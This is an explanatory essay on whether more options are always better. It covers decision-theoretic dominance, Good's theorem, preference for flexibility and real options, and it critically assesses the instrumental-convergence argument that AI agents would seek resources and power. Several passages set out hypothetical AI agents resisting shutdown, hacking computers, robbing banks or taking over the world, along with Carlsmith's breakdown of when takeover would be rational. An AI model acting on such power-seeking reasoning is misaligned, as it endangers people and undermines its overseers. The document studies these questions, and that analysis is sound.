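# Are more options always better? Optionality, resource acquisition and the limits of the dominance argument

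## The claim that more options are better, and the argument built on it

Optionality is the freedom to choose between courses of action later instead of settling on one now. Suppose an airline sells two $200 tickets for the same flight, identical except that only one is refundable. A traveller who buys the refundable ticket can either fly or cancel and get her $200 back. If she buys the other ticket and stays at home, she loses the $200. The refundable ticket therefore leaves her at least as well off as the other one, whatever happens to her plans.

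A general result in decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, is that an extra option cannot make an agent acting alone worse off if having it requires no sacrifice. The same intuition often underlies a much larger claim, that an agent with almost any goal will try to get money, energy, computing power and influence because they all widen what it can do. This larger claim is a prediction about behaviour, and it needs several assumptions beyond the mathematical result.

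### Options, dominance and games

An *option* is a course of action, an outcome or a lottery (a set of outcomes with a probability for each) that an agent can bring about if it chooses to. A *menu* is the set of options open to an agent at a given point. With the non-refundable ticket, the traveller can fly, or stay at home and lose the fare. The refundable ticket keeps both options, since she doesn't have to claim the refund, and adds a third, staying at home with her money back. The third is a *free option*, one that an agent loses nothing by acquiring, keeping, considering or ignoring.

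A *state of the world* describes everything that affects the result but is outside the agent's control. The ticket example needs only two states, one where the trip goes ahead and one where it falls through. One choice *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The refundable ticket weakly dominates the nonrefundable one because the two tie if she travels and the refund puts her $200 ahead if she does not. One choice *strictly dominates* another if it does better in every state, as the refundable ticket would if the airline cut its price to $190.

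Dominance doesn't depend on probabilities, but a small change to the options can remove it. Suppose the airline adds a nonrefundable $20 surcharge to the refundable ticket. A traveller who buys that ticket is now $20 worse off if she flies and $180 better off if she cancels, so neither ticket dominates. She has to compare the tickets' *expected utilities*. A ticket's expected utility is the sum of the values she assigns to its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If she cares only about money and values every dollar equally, the surcharge is worth paying when her chance of cancelling is above 10 percent.

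Longer sequences of choices work the same way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents them as decision trees, in which some branching points are the agent's choices and others are chance events. A *strategy* is a complete plan for the tree, and each strategy yields a lottery over final outcomes. The value of the whole tree to the agent is the expected utility of the best lottery it offers:

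u(t) = max u(l), over all lotteries l available in tree t.

An extra free branch adds lotteries to the list, and the largest number on a list cannot fall when the list gets longer. This is the core of the proof in the next section.

The traveller's result depends only on the traveller's own choices and chance. When the result also depends on what other agents choose, the situation is a *game*. A strategy in a game is again a complete plan, covering every point at which the player might have to choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

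### Omohundro and Bostrom on resources

The best-known argument that AI systems would gather resources comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Instrumental convergence*, an article from about 2016 on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, takes its central example from the published paper: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The resources are space, time, matter and free energy.

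In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, Omohundro argued that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws, so Omohundro expected it to end up close to the rational agent of economics textbooks. Such an agent, he argued, would protect its goals, resist being switched off and gather resources.

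Omohundro's running example is a robot that values only winning at chess. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot therefore develops subgoals that lead it to break into computers and rob banks, since its chess goal gives it no reason not to. It will also want resources early, both to use them for longer and to keep others from using them. If someone else already holds them, the methods he lists for getting them range from trade to murder.

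The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. The thesis is that certain means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals (things an agent values for their own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also listed keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return keeps most people out of trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody has a drive to file one. Arbital similarly points out that passengers buy plane tickets to get somewhere, and that we can't infer from this that they enjoy buying tickets.

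People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and friends, but Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no society to compete in would still want more than modest resources. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any project, including faster computers, backups and defences. Once it could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves, one successful launch would be enough to colonise a large part of the observable universe. Expansion would then take so little effort that even very small gains would justify more of it. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep collecting resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

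That last example depends on the agent having nothing better to do, as Bostrom said. His other caveats are just as important. Acquiring more may often not be worth the investment for agents that lack cheap technology or compete with others of similar power. A latecomer might find that others have already taken the accessible cosmos. Where an agent cannot rule out powerful rivals, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

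Tarsney notes that *power*, an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, plays little explicit role in the original papers, and that many later researchers made it central. Their focus on it is natural, because survival, information and resources all add to an agent's power. But the formal definitions of power differ, and the argument's plausibility depends partly on which one is used.

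### The argument in five premises

Omohundro and Bostrom did not number their steps. Spelled out, and linked to the result about free options, the reasoning needs at least these premises:

1. A free extra option never makes the agent's situation worse.
2. Resources and power add options.
3. The added options are worth more than they cost.
4. The agent's later choices will serve its present goals.
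5. Nobody else changes their behaviour in response.

The conclusion is that agents with almost any goal will acquire resources and power. A background assumption is that the agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney adopts it but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

Premise 1 generalises the refundable ticket example. Bostrom mentions a similar claim about information. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus the expected value of the best decision made without it, which is never negative. He adds that the model is idealised, since it assumes, among other things, that other agents cannot see into the learner's mind.

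Premise 2 is a truism under some definitions of power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is good to have by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are good to have in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that future robots will hoard candles. Defining power as having more options gives the premise some content, but more options can also have costs, since they take longer to think through and may breed resentment in people who have fewer. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments, most reward functions (rules that score how well an agent is doing) make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

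To show that agents will choose a means, as premise 3 requires, one has to show that it is better than the alternatives as well as better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, you want to go to San Francisco and one seller offers a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it may well be better than staying put, but another seller charges $400. Arbital holds that "acquire resources", stated that broadly, probably passes this test, since it is hard to see how a policy of never acquiring any would do better for most goals. A narrower plan, such as mining with pickaxes, could easily fail it.

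How easy resources must be to acquire before an agent will seek them depends on what else the agent cares about. Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* discusses a version of Bostrom's paperclip case. Suppose you want to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with your family. Taking over the world would let you check the paperclip more thoroughly, but it would keep you away from home for a month. Staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip is clearly better. Takeover would be the better choice only if you had to give up almost nothing for it.

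Some people reply that a superintelligence would face much lower costs than humans do. Gallow objects that this reply relies on an unstated assumption about the agent's desires, because a cost is something an agent does not want. The objection seems right about costs such as a dislike of stealing. It seems weaker for energy or materials, because using them up leaves less for almost any project the agent might have, and a more capable agent may need less of them.

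Premise 4 is easy to miss because it is usually built into the mathematics. Tarsney's formula for the value of a tree assumes that the agent will maximise the same utility function at every later choice. Without this assumption, an extra option can leave the agent worse off. A traveller may prefer a non-refundable ticket if she knows that on the morning of the flight she will feel lazy and cancel a trip she now wants to make. An artificial agent's goals can change more drastically. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Any resources it had gathered for its library would then serve its new goal. He and Bostrom both concluded that agents will usually try to protect their goals, so an agent has to work to keep premise 4 true, and it may fail.

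For premise 5, suppose the traveller is visiting a friend who knows that she can cancel at no loss. The friend may then decide not to keep the weekend free. The refund did no harm when only the weather and her own plans were uncertain, but here it can change what someone else does. Omohundro's talk includes a case that also depends on how others respond. An agent might add a taste for retaliation to its own utility function, even for retaliation that harms the agent too, and let its rivals see the change, because rivals who believe the threat may leave it alone.

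The phrase "almost any goal" requires some way of counting goals, and Arbital proposes a rough one. It starts with all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keeps those that work as utility functions an agent could realistically compute and pursue. It then divides the possible policies into two classes, such as those that acquire more resources and those that do not. Acquiring resources counts as convergent if it appears that, for at least 90 percent of these utility functions, the best policy an agent could find is in the first class. Arbital calls the threshold arbitrary, and nobody does the count. Under this definition, the thesis allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants to use as little matter as possible.

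### Good to have, rational to pursue, pursued in fact

In his definition, Bostrom says that certain means would raise the chances of success for many goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. This inference involves at least three separate claims: that having more options would be good for an agent, that pursuing them is rational for it overall, and that agents will in fact pursue them.

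Gallow separates the first two with an example from his own life. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. An artificial agent can be in the same position. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or develop technology would only delay the delivery.

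Carlsmith, in a later treatment of the same framework, breaks the question of overall rationality into parts. An employee is wondering whether to hack her company's payment system. She puts the chance of getting away with it at one half. If she succeeds she gets about $10 million and a life on the run, and she will have had to lie and steal along the way. If she fails, she may go to prison. Against all this stands her ordinary job. With p for the chance of success, the theft is rational for her only if

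p × (value of the pay-out − cost of the path) + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of the best alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping her job is worth 0 to her, the money is worth 10, lying and stealing count for −4, and failure is worth −20. Success is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, so at even odds the theft has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −7. She should keep her job unless her chance of success is above about 77 percent, even though the money would still be useful to her.

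Carlsmith uses this breakdown to explain why the classic argument looks so strong to the people who accept it. They tend to picture a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Failure then hardly matters, because p is close to 1. The agent's objections to particular routes mostly stop mattering too, because with so many available it can probably find one it does not mind taking. It then only has to prefer the result of takeover to the alternative, by any margin. If takeover is difficult, the possibility of failure, the agent's objections to the routes and the size of that margin all matter again.

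David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a slightly different distinction. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about what agents will likely do Goal Pursuit, and he argues that agents with several goals can satisfy the first without the second. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. The conclusion that agents "will acquire resources and power" does not specify an amount, so evidence for the modest reading can easily be mistaken for evidence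 for the extreme one.

An agent may never carry out a plan that is rational by its own standards. It may not think of the plan, like Carlsmith's example of a guiltless sociopath to whom it does not occur to rob an elderly neighbour. It may also fail to follow through, like someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then stays at home. Arbital, which is sympathetic to instrumental convergence, also denies that the thesis is a forecast and treats it as a description of what most possible agents would do by default. Developers might deliberately build an agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects, and the thesis leaves open how likely they are to try and whether they would succeed.

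## Why a free extra option never hurts an agent acting alone

An agent that picks one option from a menu gets what that option is worth to it. If it always picks the best one, the whole menu is worth as much as its best option. Write u(a) for the value of option a and v(M) for the value of menu M:

v(M) = max u(a), over all options a in M.

Now take a larger menu N that contains everything in M and something else besides. The best option in M is also in N, so the best option in N is at least as good:

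v(N) ≥ v(M).

This proves premise 1. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow call the step the Principle of Maximization and treat it as trivial when there are finitely many options. The principle holds for any preferences that can be expressed as a score for each option, so the agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility.

The proof does assume the following about the agent:

- It picks the option that is best by its present standards.
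- Each option is worth the same to it whatever else is on the menu.
- It can ignore the extra option at no cost.

### Why the gain may be zero

The sign in the result is ≥ rather than > because the new option may be useless. If the airline offers our traveller a free connection to a city she doesn't want to visit, her menu is longer but worth the same as before.

Even a useful option normally gives only weak dominance, as the refund did for the traveller. If an agent knows the state when it chooses, the larger menu is strictly better in every state only if each state has some new option that beats all the old ones, though it need not be the same option each time. If the airline added a free upgrade as well as the refund, the traveller would be better off with the upgrade when she travels and with the refund when she doesn't. Dominance is only weak if there is even one state in which she would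 stick with an old option.

Tarsney proves two similar results about agents whose goals we don't know. If one decision tree offers every lottery that another offers and some more, every expected utility maximiser values the first tree at least as highly, and some value it more. If the second tree's lotteries also all lie in the interior of the first tree's set, so that the larger set extends past them in every direction, then every such agent that prefers some outcome to another values the first tree more. The proof of the second result starts from the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. The agent prefers the new lottery, which is in the larger set because the old one was in its interior.

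The difference matters for the larger argument about resources because an agent that is indifferent between two menus has no reason to go to even the slightest trouble for the longer one. Weak dominance implies only that the agent won't give anything up, or run a risk, to get the shorter one.

### Preference for flexibility

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each option is worth to it. But people often choose a menu before they know what they will want from it, as when someone books a restaurant for next week. The economist Tjalling Koopmans discussed this uncertainty about future preferences in 1964, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what it implies for choices between menus.

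Kreps considers a person who chooses a set of objects now and will choose a single object from it later. With a finite number of objects, his axioms for her ranking of the sets are these:

1. She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is transitive: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
2. She likes a menu at least as much as any menu it contains.
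3. If adding certain objects to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in some other way.

Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when one can find a finite set of *subjective states*, which we can think of as possible future tastes, and a utility U(a, s) for each object a in each state s, such that she ranks menus by

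v(M) = Σ max U(a, s),

where the maximum is over the objects a in M and the sum is over the states s. In other words, she values a menu as if she expected to learn her taste and then pick whatever suited it best. The probabilities of the tastes are already included in the utilities.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak next week. The one she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 0. The restaurant may also serve soup, which is worth 6 to her either way. The last column averages the two before it.

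| Menu | If she fancies fish | If she fancies steak | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Steak | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Soup | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fish and soup | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Fish, steak and soup | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Fish alone and steak alone are each worth 5, but the menu with both is worth 10. If she already knew her taste, combining two menus could never give her more than the better of the two. Soup is worth the most as the only dish, but it adds nothing to a menu with fish and steak, because she would never order it there. So the value of adding an option depends on which options the agent already has.

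The simple formula for v(M) still holds if we treat the diner's options as plans for what to order in each mood. She has one plan if the menu has only fish, and four if it also has steak: always fish, always steak, whichever she fancies, and whichever she doesn't. These plans are worth 5, 5, 10 and 0, so the best is worth 10. Applying the formula to the dishes themselves would give only 5, because each dish is worth 5 today. Adding steak gives her more plans and removes none, so the original proof applies unchanged.

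Kreps's second axiom is that extra options never hurt, so his theorem can't be independent evidence for that claim. The theorem shows instead that if someone never minds extra options and satisfies the other axioms, we can describe her as keeping her options open for tastes she might turn out to have, even if she never mentions any.

We can't infer from her choices how likely she thinks those tastes are. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard representations cannot separate tastes from beliefs. A one-in-two chance of a craving worth 10 adds as much to a menu's value as a one-in-four chance of a craving worth 20. So the diner might think she will probably want steak, but would want fish very badly if she wanted it at all, and still rank every menu in the table the same way. Sadowski avoids this problem by letting her ranking vary with circumstances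 that an observer can see.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enriched the set of things the agent can choose, which gave them uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not. They also allowed for agents who sometimes prefer fewer options, like a dieter who would rather not see the dessert list. The diner in the table is a simpler case because she wants her future self to have whichever dish she then fancies, fish or steak. If she regarded a craving for steak as a weakness, she would not count satisfying it as a gain, and a menu with steak on it might look worse to her today.

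### Why free information never has negative expected value

Information can add options, just as a longer menu does. The best-known result on this is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything we know about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so he asked why we should prefer to bet using the second.

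Good answered that decisions based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility as decisions based on less, provided the evidence is free. Before him, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death, Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had independently proved the theorem in 1954.

Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(E) for the probability of a result and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of an act once the agent has learned that result. In the compact version of the proof that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out before criticising it, the two quantities to compare are

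choosing now: max over acts of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

looking first: Σ P(E) × max over acts of EU(A | E)

where both sums are over the possible results. An agent that chooses now has to use the same act for all of them. An agent that looks first can use the best act for each. The average of the maxima can't be less than the maximum of the averages, so looking first is at least as good.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or it can give each state the regime that is best for that state. The second policy does at least as well in every state, and therefore in the country as a whole.

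They also work through a bet on a horse, Red Rum, that wins or loses $1. To put numbers on it, suppose a tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that Red Rum's chance of winning is 80 percent if the tipster forecasts a win and 40 percent if he forecasts a loss. Red Rum's overall chance is then 60 percent, so betting without the tip has an expected profit of 60 − 40 = 20 cents. If you hear the tip first, you will bet only when it forecasts a win, and your expected profit on those bets is 80 − 20 = 60 cents. That happens half the time, so your overall expected profit is 30 cents, which is 10 cents more than without the tip.

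If Red Rum's chance after an unfavourable forecast were 55 percent instead, you would bet whatever the tipster said, so the tip would be worth nothing. Information has positive value only if it might change what you do, just as a new dish adds value only if you might order it. The theorem is only about what you should expect beforehand, so a favourable tip will still sometimes lead you to back a loser.

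Tarsney's way of drawing the decision makes the link with premise 1 exact. He represents learning something as a chance event, after which the agent faces the same acts as before, whatever it has learned. In the Red Rum case, someone who doesn't listen has two options, to bet or not to bet. Someone who listens can follow any of four plans:

- bet whatever the tipster says;
- don't bet, whatever the tipster says;
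- bet only if the forecast is favourable;
- bet only if it is unfavourable.

The first two plans give the same lotteries as betting and not betting without the tip. Listening therefore keeps both original options and adds two more. In general, with n acts and k possible results, there are nᵏ plans, and n of them ignore the result. Good's theorem is that v(N) ≥ v(M) when the options are plans.

The proof for menus shows only that the agent would do at least as well if it could choose a plan now and have it carried out. Ahmed and Salow accept this claim, which they call Conditionality, and note that it holds even if the agent learns nothing. The agent could program a computer to place the bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect. Good's theorem also requires that an agent that looks before choosing will follow the plan it would have chosen beforehand. An ordinary expected utility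 maximiser that updates its beliefs in the standard way will do so, but agents with certain attitudes to risk may not. The theorem also covers only agents acting alone, since in a game a rival that knows the agent has looked may change its behaviour.

### Dworkin, Sen and what counts as the same option

The everyday version of the proof is that an extra option can't hurt you because you don't have to take it. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of class notes from Pomona College, gives the reasoning that you can't be worse off if you don't want the option, and you will be better off if you do. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, reprinted 1988) that the conclusion is false.

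Some of the drawbacks of choice he had in mind don't contradict the theorem. Comparing options takes time and effort, so an option you have to think about isn't free. Other people may also pressure you to use an option once you have it, and then you are no longer acting alone. Responsibility is the difficult case. If no prenatal test exists for an illness, a couple whose child is born with it have been unlucky. Once they can take a test, declining it is a decision, and they may blame themselves for the result.

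Suppose, with invented numbers, that having no test available is worth 0 to such a couple. Taking the test is worth −2, because they dread it, and declining an available test is worth −3, because of the responsibility. When the test becomes available, the value of their best option falls from 0 to −2, even though the test is free and optional. The new option has lowered the value of going untested from 0 to −3, while the proof assumes that adding an option doesn't change the value of the existing ones.

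A milder doubt is that more choice stops being useful after a certain point. *Do we have too much choice?*, an article in political philosophy, lists Dworkin among several theorists who hold or seem to assume this "Sufficiency View", with the threshold near what well-off people in rich liberal countries already have. The view is compatible with the theorem, which does not imply that extra options bring a gain. The theorem conflicts only with the stronger worry that extra options make people worse off.

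The economist Amartya Sen challenged the same assumption in a different way. In one of his examples, a guest would like an apple but finds only one left in the basket. She takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Under standard theories of choice, this is inconsistent, because adding a second apple shouldn't reverse her preference between taking the first one and taking nothing, yet her behaviour is sensible. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that such cases arise because people can care about the process of choosing, including who makes the choice, as well as the outcome.

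In Sen's example the larger menu helps the guest, so it isn't a counterexample to premise 1. It does contradict the claim that an unused option adds nothing, because the second apple stays in the basket and its only effect is to make it polite to take the first. People who value freedom of choice for its own sake would also give some weight to unused options. But *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) argues that this view commits its supporters to five conditions that lead to a paradox.

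Some choices that change with the menu don't raise this difficulty. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a customer orders salmon when the restaurant seems to offer only salmon and steak, but switches to steak when the waiter adds that there are also fried snails and frogs' legs. He wants neither of these, but he takes them as a sign that the cook is good, and he would trust a good cook with a steak. The longer menu gives him information, which by Good's theorem he should be glad to have.

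The usual way to defend the theorem is to describe the options more fully. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, observes that people who offer such counterexamples generally assume that utility depends only on material goods. Sen's guest cares about manners as well as fruit, so taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options for her, with different values, and her choices are consistent. Likewise, having no test available and declining one can have different values for the couple.

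After the redescription, the larger menu N no longer contains the smaller menu M. The couple used to have the option of going without a test that didn't exist. Now they can take the test or decline it, and neither is the option they had before. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the drop in value from 0 to −2 doesn't refute it. Schwarz's best counterexample to Good's theorem has the same structure. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography, unless you already know who the villain is. The free information replaces the option of reading an unspoiled novel with the option of reading a spoiled one.

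If we take this move too far and count every difference between menus as a difference between options, then no menu ever contains another, and the theorem is true but useless. The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Bad manners would then count as a difference, while a mere liking for chicken on days when duck is also available would not. But someone still has to judge which preferences are rational, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

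The theorem holds only for extra options that leave the old ones unchanged, and this has to be checked case by case. The check is meaningful only if we settle what the agent cares about before looking at which menu it prefers. A refundable ticket passes because being able to cancel doesn't change the flight. The option of a prenatal test passes only if having the choice wouldn't make the couple feel responsible for the outcome.

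Tarsney's agents meet the dominance argument's conditions by definition. They assign utilities to a fixed list of final outcomes, and they value a situation without regard to the alternatives they turned down or to their own past choices. An agent that wants only paperclips fits this description. If an agent also cares how it got the paperclips, each outcome on the list would have to include its history. A larger menu that seemed to contain every option on a smaller one might then share none of them.

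## What it costs to acquire options and keep them open

Most things that would widen an agent's options require it to give something up. Money takes time to earn, tools need upkeep, and a student who takes a second major has fewer hours for the first. Premise 3, that the added options are worth more than what the agent gives up for them, therefore depends on how much it has to give up, and can be true for one agent and false for another.

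Gallow thinks people obscure this when they say that a superintelligent agent "will be incentivised" to get resources. They may mean that the agent would be better off with the resources, or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The first claim is much easier to establish but, as his billionaire example showed, we can infer little from it alone about what the agent will do.

Suppose the agent in his example, which only wants to bring you a quart of milk quickly, can make the trip in 40 minutes on foot or 15 by bicycle, but needs 30 minutes to find a bicycle. Getting the bicycle would bring the total to 45 minutes, so the agent should walk. If it had two trips to make, it would need 60 minutes with the bicycle, including the search, and 80 on foot, so it should get the bicycle. The time spent acquiring a resource can therefore be worthwhile for a long job but not for a short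 one. Many of the stock examples in this literature, such as calculating the digits of pi, have no natural end, which makes acquiring resources look more worthwhile than it is for an errand. Gallow points out that even in those examples, an agent might rather not take time away from its calculations. That presumably depends on whether it wants digits soon or as many as possible in the long run.

### The value of waiting

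Economists have studied what an agent gives up to keep options open most closely for choices that can be put off but not undone. Anthony Fisher and Kenneth Arrow published a model of such a choice in 1974, and Fisher restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in the next period. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know what the land will be worth developed or undeveloped, but will find out before the next period begins.

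Many planners replace the unknown future benefits with their averages, and Fisher admits to doing this himself. This undervalues leaving the land alone, because it ignores that the later decision will be better informed. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

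Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought similar reasoning to a wide audience in business economics with a 1994 book. Much business investment is hard to reverse because the equipment is specialised. A steel plant can only make steel, so its resale value falls if demand for steel falls (Pindyck 1990, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*).

One of the book's examples, which *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks, is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of 1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 10 today. If the investor builds now, she pays 1,600, earns 200 this year and can expect an average of 200 a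 year after that:

−1,600 + 200 + 200 × 10 = 600

If she waits a year and the price rises, the factory will then be worth 300 at once plus 3,000 for the later years, or 3,300. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 1,100, so she won't build it. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 ≈ 773

where dividing by 1.1 converts next year's money into today's.

| Plan | Value today |
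|---|---|
| Build now | 600 |
| Build next year whatever the price | 545 |
| Build next year only if the price rises | 773 |

Business schools usually teach that an investor should invest if the expected income, in today's money, is at least as large as the cost. By that rule she should build the factory, since its expected income exceeds its cost by 600. But she gets 173 more by waiting, so she should pay up to that amount, the option value, for the right to decide next year. Pindyck writes that investing "kills" the option, and he counts the 773 she could expect from waiting as part of the cost. The factory then costs 1,600 + 773 = 2,373, which is more than the 2,200 it is worth.

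The middle row of the table shows where the 173 comes from. An investor who waits but ignores the news is about 55 worse off than one who builds now, because she loses a year's income of 200 and saves only 145 by paying later. Using the news adds about 227, because it keeps her from building a factory that would lose money. The difference, allowing for rounding, is the 173 she gains from being able to wait.

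In the two literatures, "option value" refers to different numbers in this calculation. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the concept from environmental economics measures the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 227 here. Dixit and Pindyck's concept measures the net gain from being able to wait, which is 173. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but later conceded that they match only in special cases. The relevant number for Premise 3 is 173, because it already includes the cost of the delay.

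In this example, the investor has no reason to wait unless the news could change her decision. If the price were going to be either 220 or 180, she would build in both cases. Waiting would then be worth only 545, so she should build now. An agent that keeps an option open without expecting to learn anything relevant usually only loses by waiting, unless the project itself will be better later.

The example also shows that keeping options open and acquiring resources can require opposite choices. The factory is a resource, and the investor keeps her options open by not buying it yet. She still has her 1,600, which she can spend on almost anything, while a widget factory only makes widgets. The claim that resources add options holds much better for money than for specialised equipment.

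Sometimes every available choice rules out some later option. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. Delaying emissions controls avoids spending money that nobody could recover if the controls turned out to be unnecessary, but it also allows warming that may be irreversible. The advice to keep one's options open doesn't settle whether to delay, so the planner has to compare the value of the options that each choice preserves.

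### When waiting stops paying

Omohundro's chess robot would acquire resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Both reasons apply to the factory and count against waiting.

An investor who waits loses the income the factory would have earned in the meantime. If the factory cost less than about 1,283 to build, that loss would outweigh the benefit of being able to back out if the price fell, so she should build at once. Pindyck makes the same calculation with all the amounts halved and gets a threshold of $642.

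The risk of losing the opportunity works in the same direction. A patent or a mining lease may be about to expire, or a competitor may be about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. Write λ for the probability that the opportunity disappears before next year. Waiting is still the better choice only if

(1 − λ) × 773 > 600

which means that λ must be below about 22 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, waiting is worth 695 and the investor should still wait. At 30 percent it is worth 541 and she should build. The break-even risk is the option value divided by the total value of waiting, 173/773, so a small option value can't justify much risk. This treats λ as a fixed fact about the world, which it won't be if the competitor is also watching her.

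A fee for holding the option has a similar effect. If the landowner charged 200 to reserve the site for a year, waiting would leave the investor with 573, so she should build now even if she were certain nobody else would take the site.

The case for delay is strongest when the agent can only invest fully or not at all. It holds less generally when the agent can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it still holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

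The size of the option value also varies a great deal. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements. That survey had only 158 respondents, and the choice was hypothetical. Neither result gives a general figure that we could use for agents with unknown goals.

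### The cost of considering options

Even if someone gives an agent options for nothing, it may have to spend time and effort working out what they are worth. Imagine a very long list of options whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can find out what an option is worth only by inspecting it, which costs 0.01, and it then takes the best one it has seen. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so if the agent decides in advance to inspect n of them, it can expect to end up with

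n/(n + 1) − 0.01n.

The nth inspection raises the expected value of the best option by 1/(n(n + 1)). For the ninth inspection this is 1/90, slightly more than the cost, and for the tenth it is 1/110, slightly less. The agent should therefore inspect nine options, for an expected net value of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. If it inspected a hundred, its expected net value would be about −0.01.

A faster thinker should consider more options, but the number should grow by a smaller factor than its speed. If inspecting each option took a hundredth of the time, the best number to inspect would rise from 9 to 99, which is only eleven times as many. The agent would still leave most of a very long list unread.

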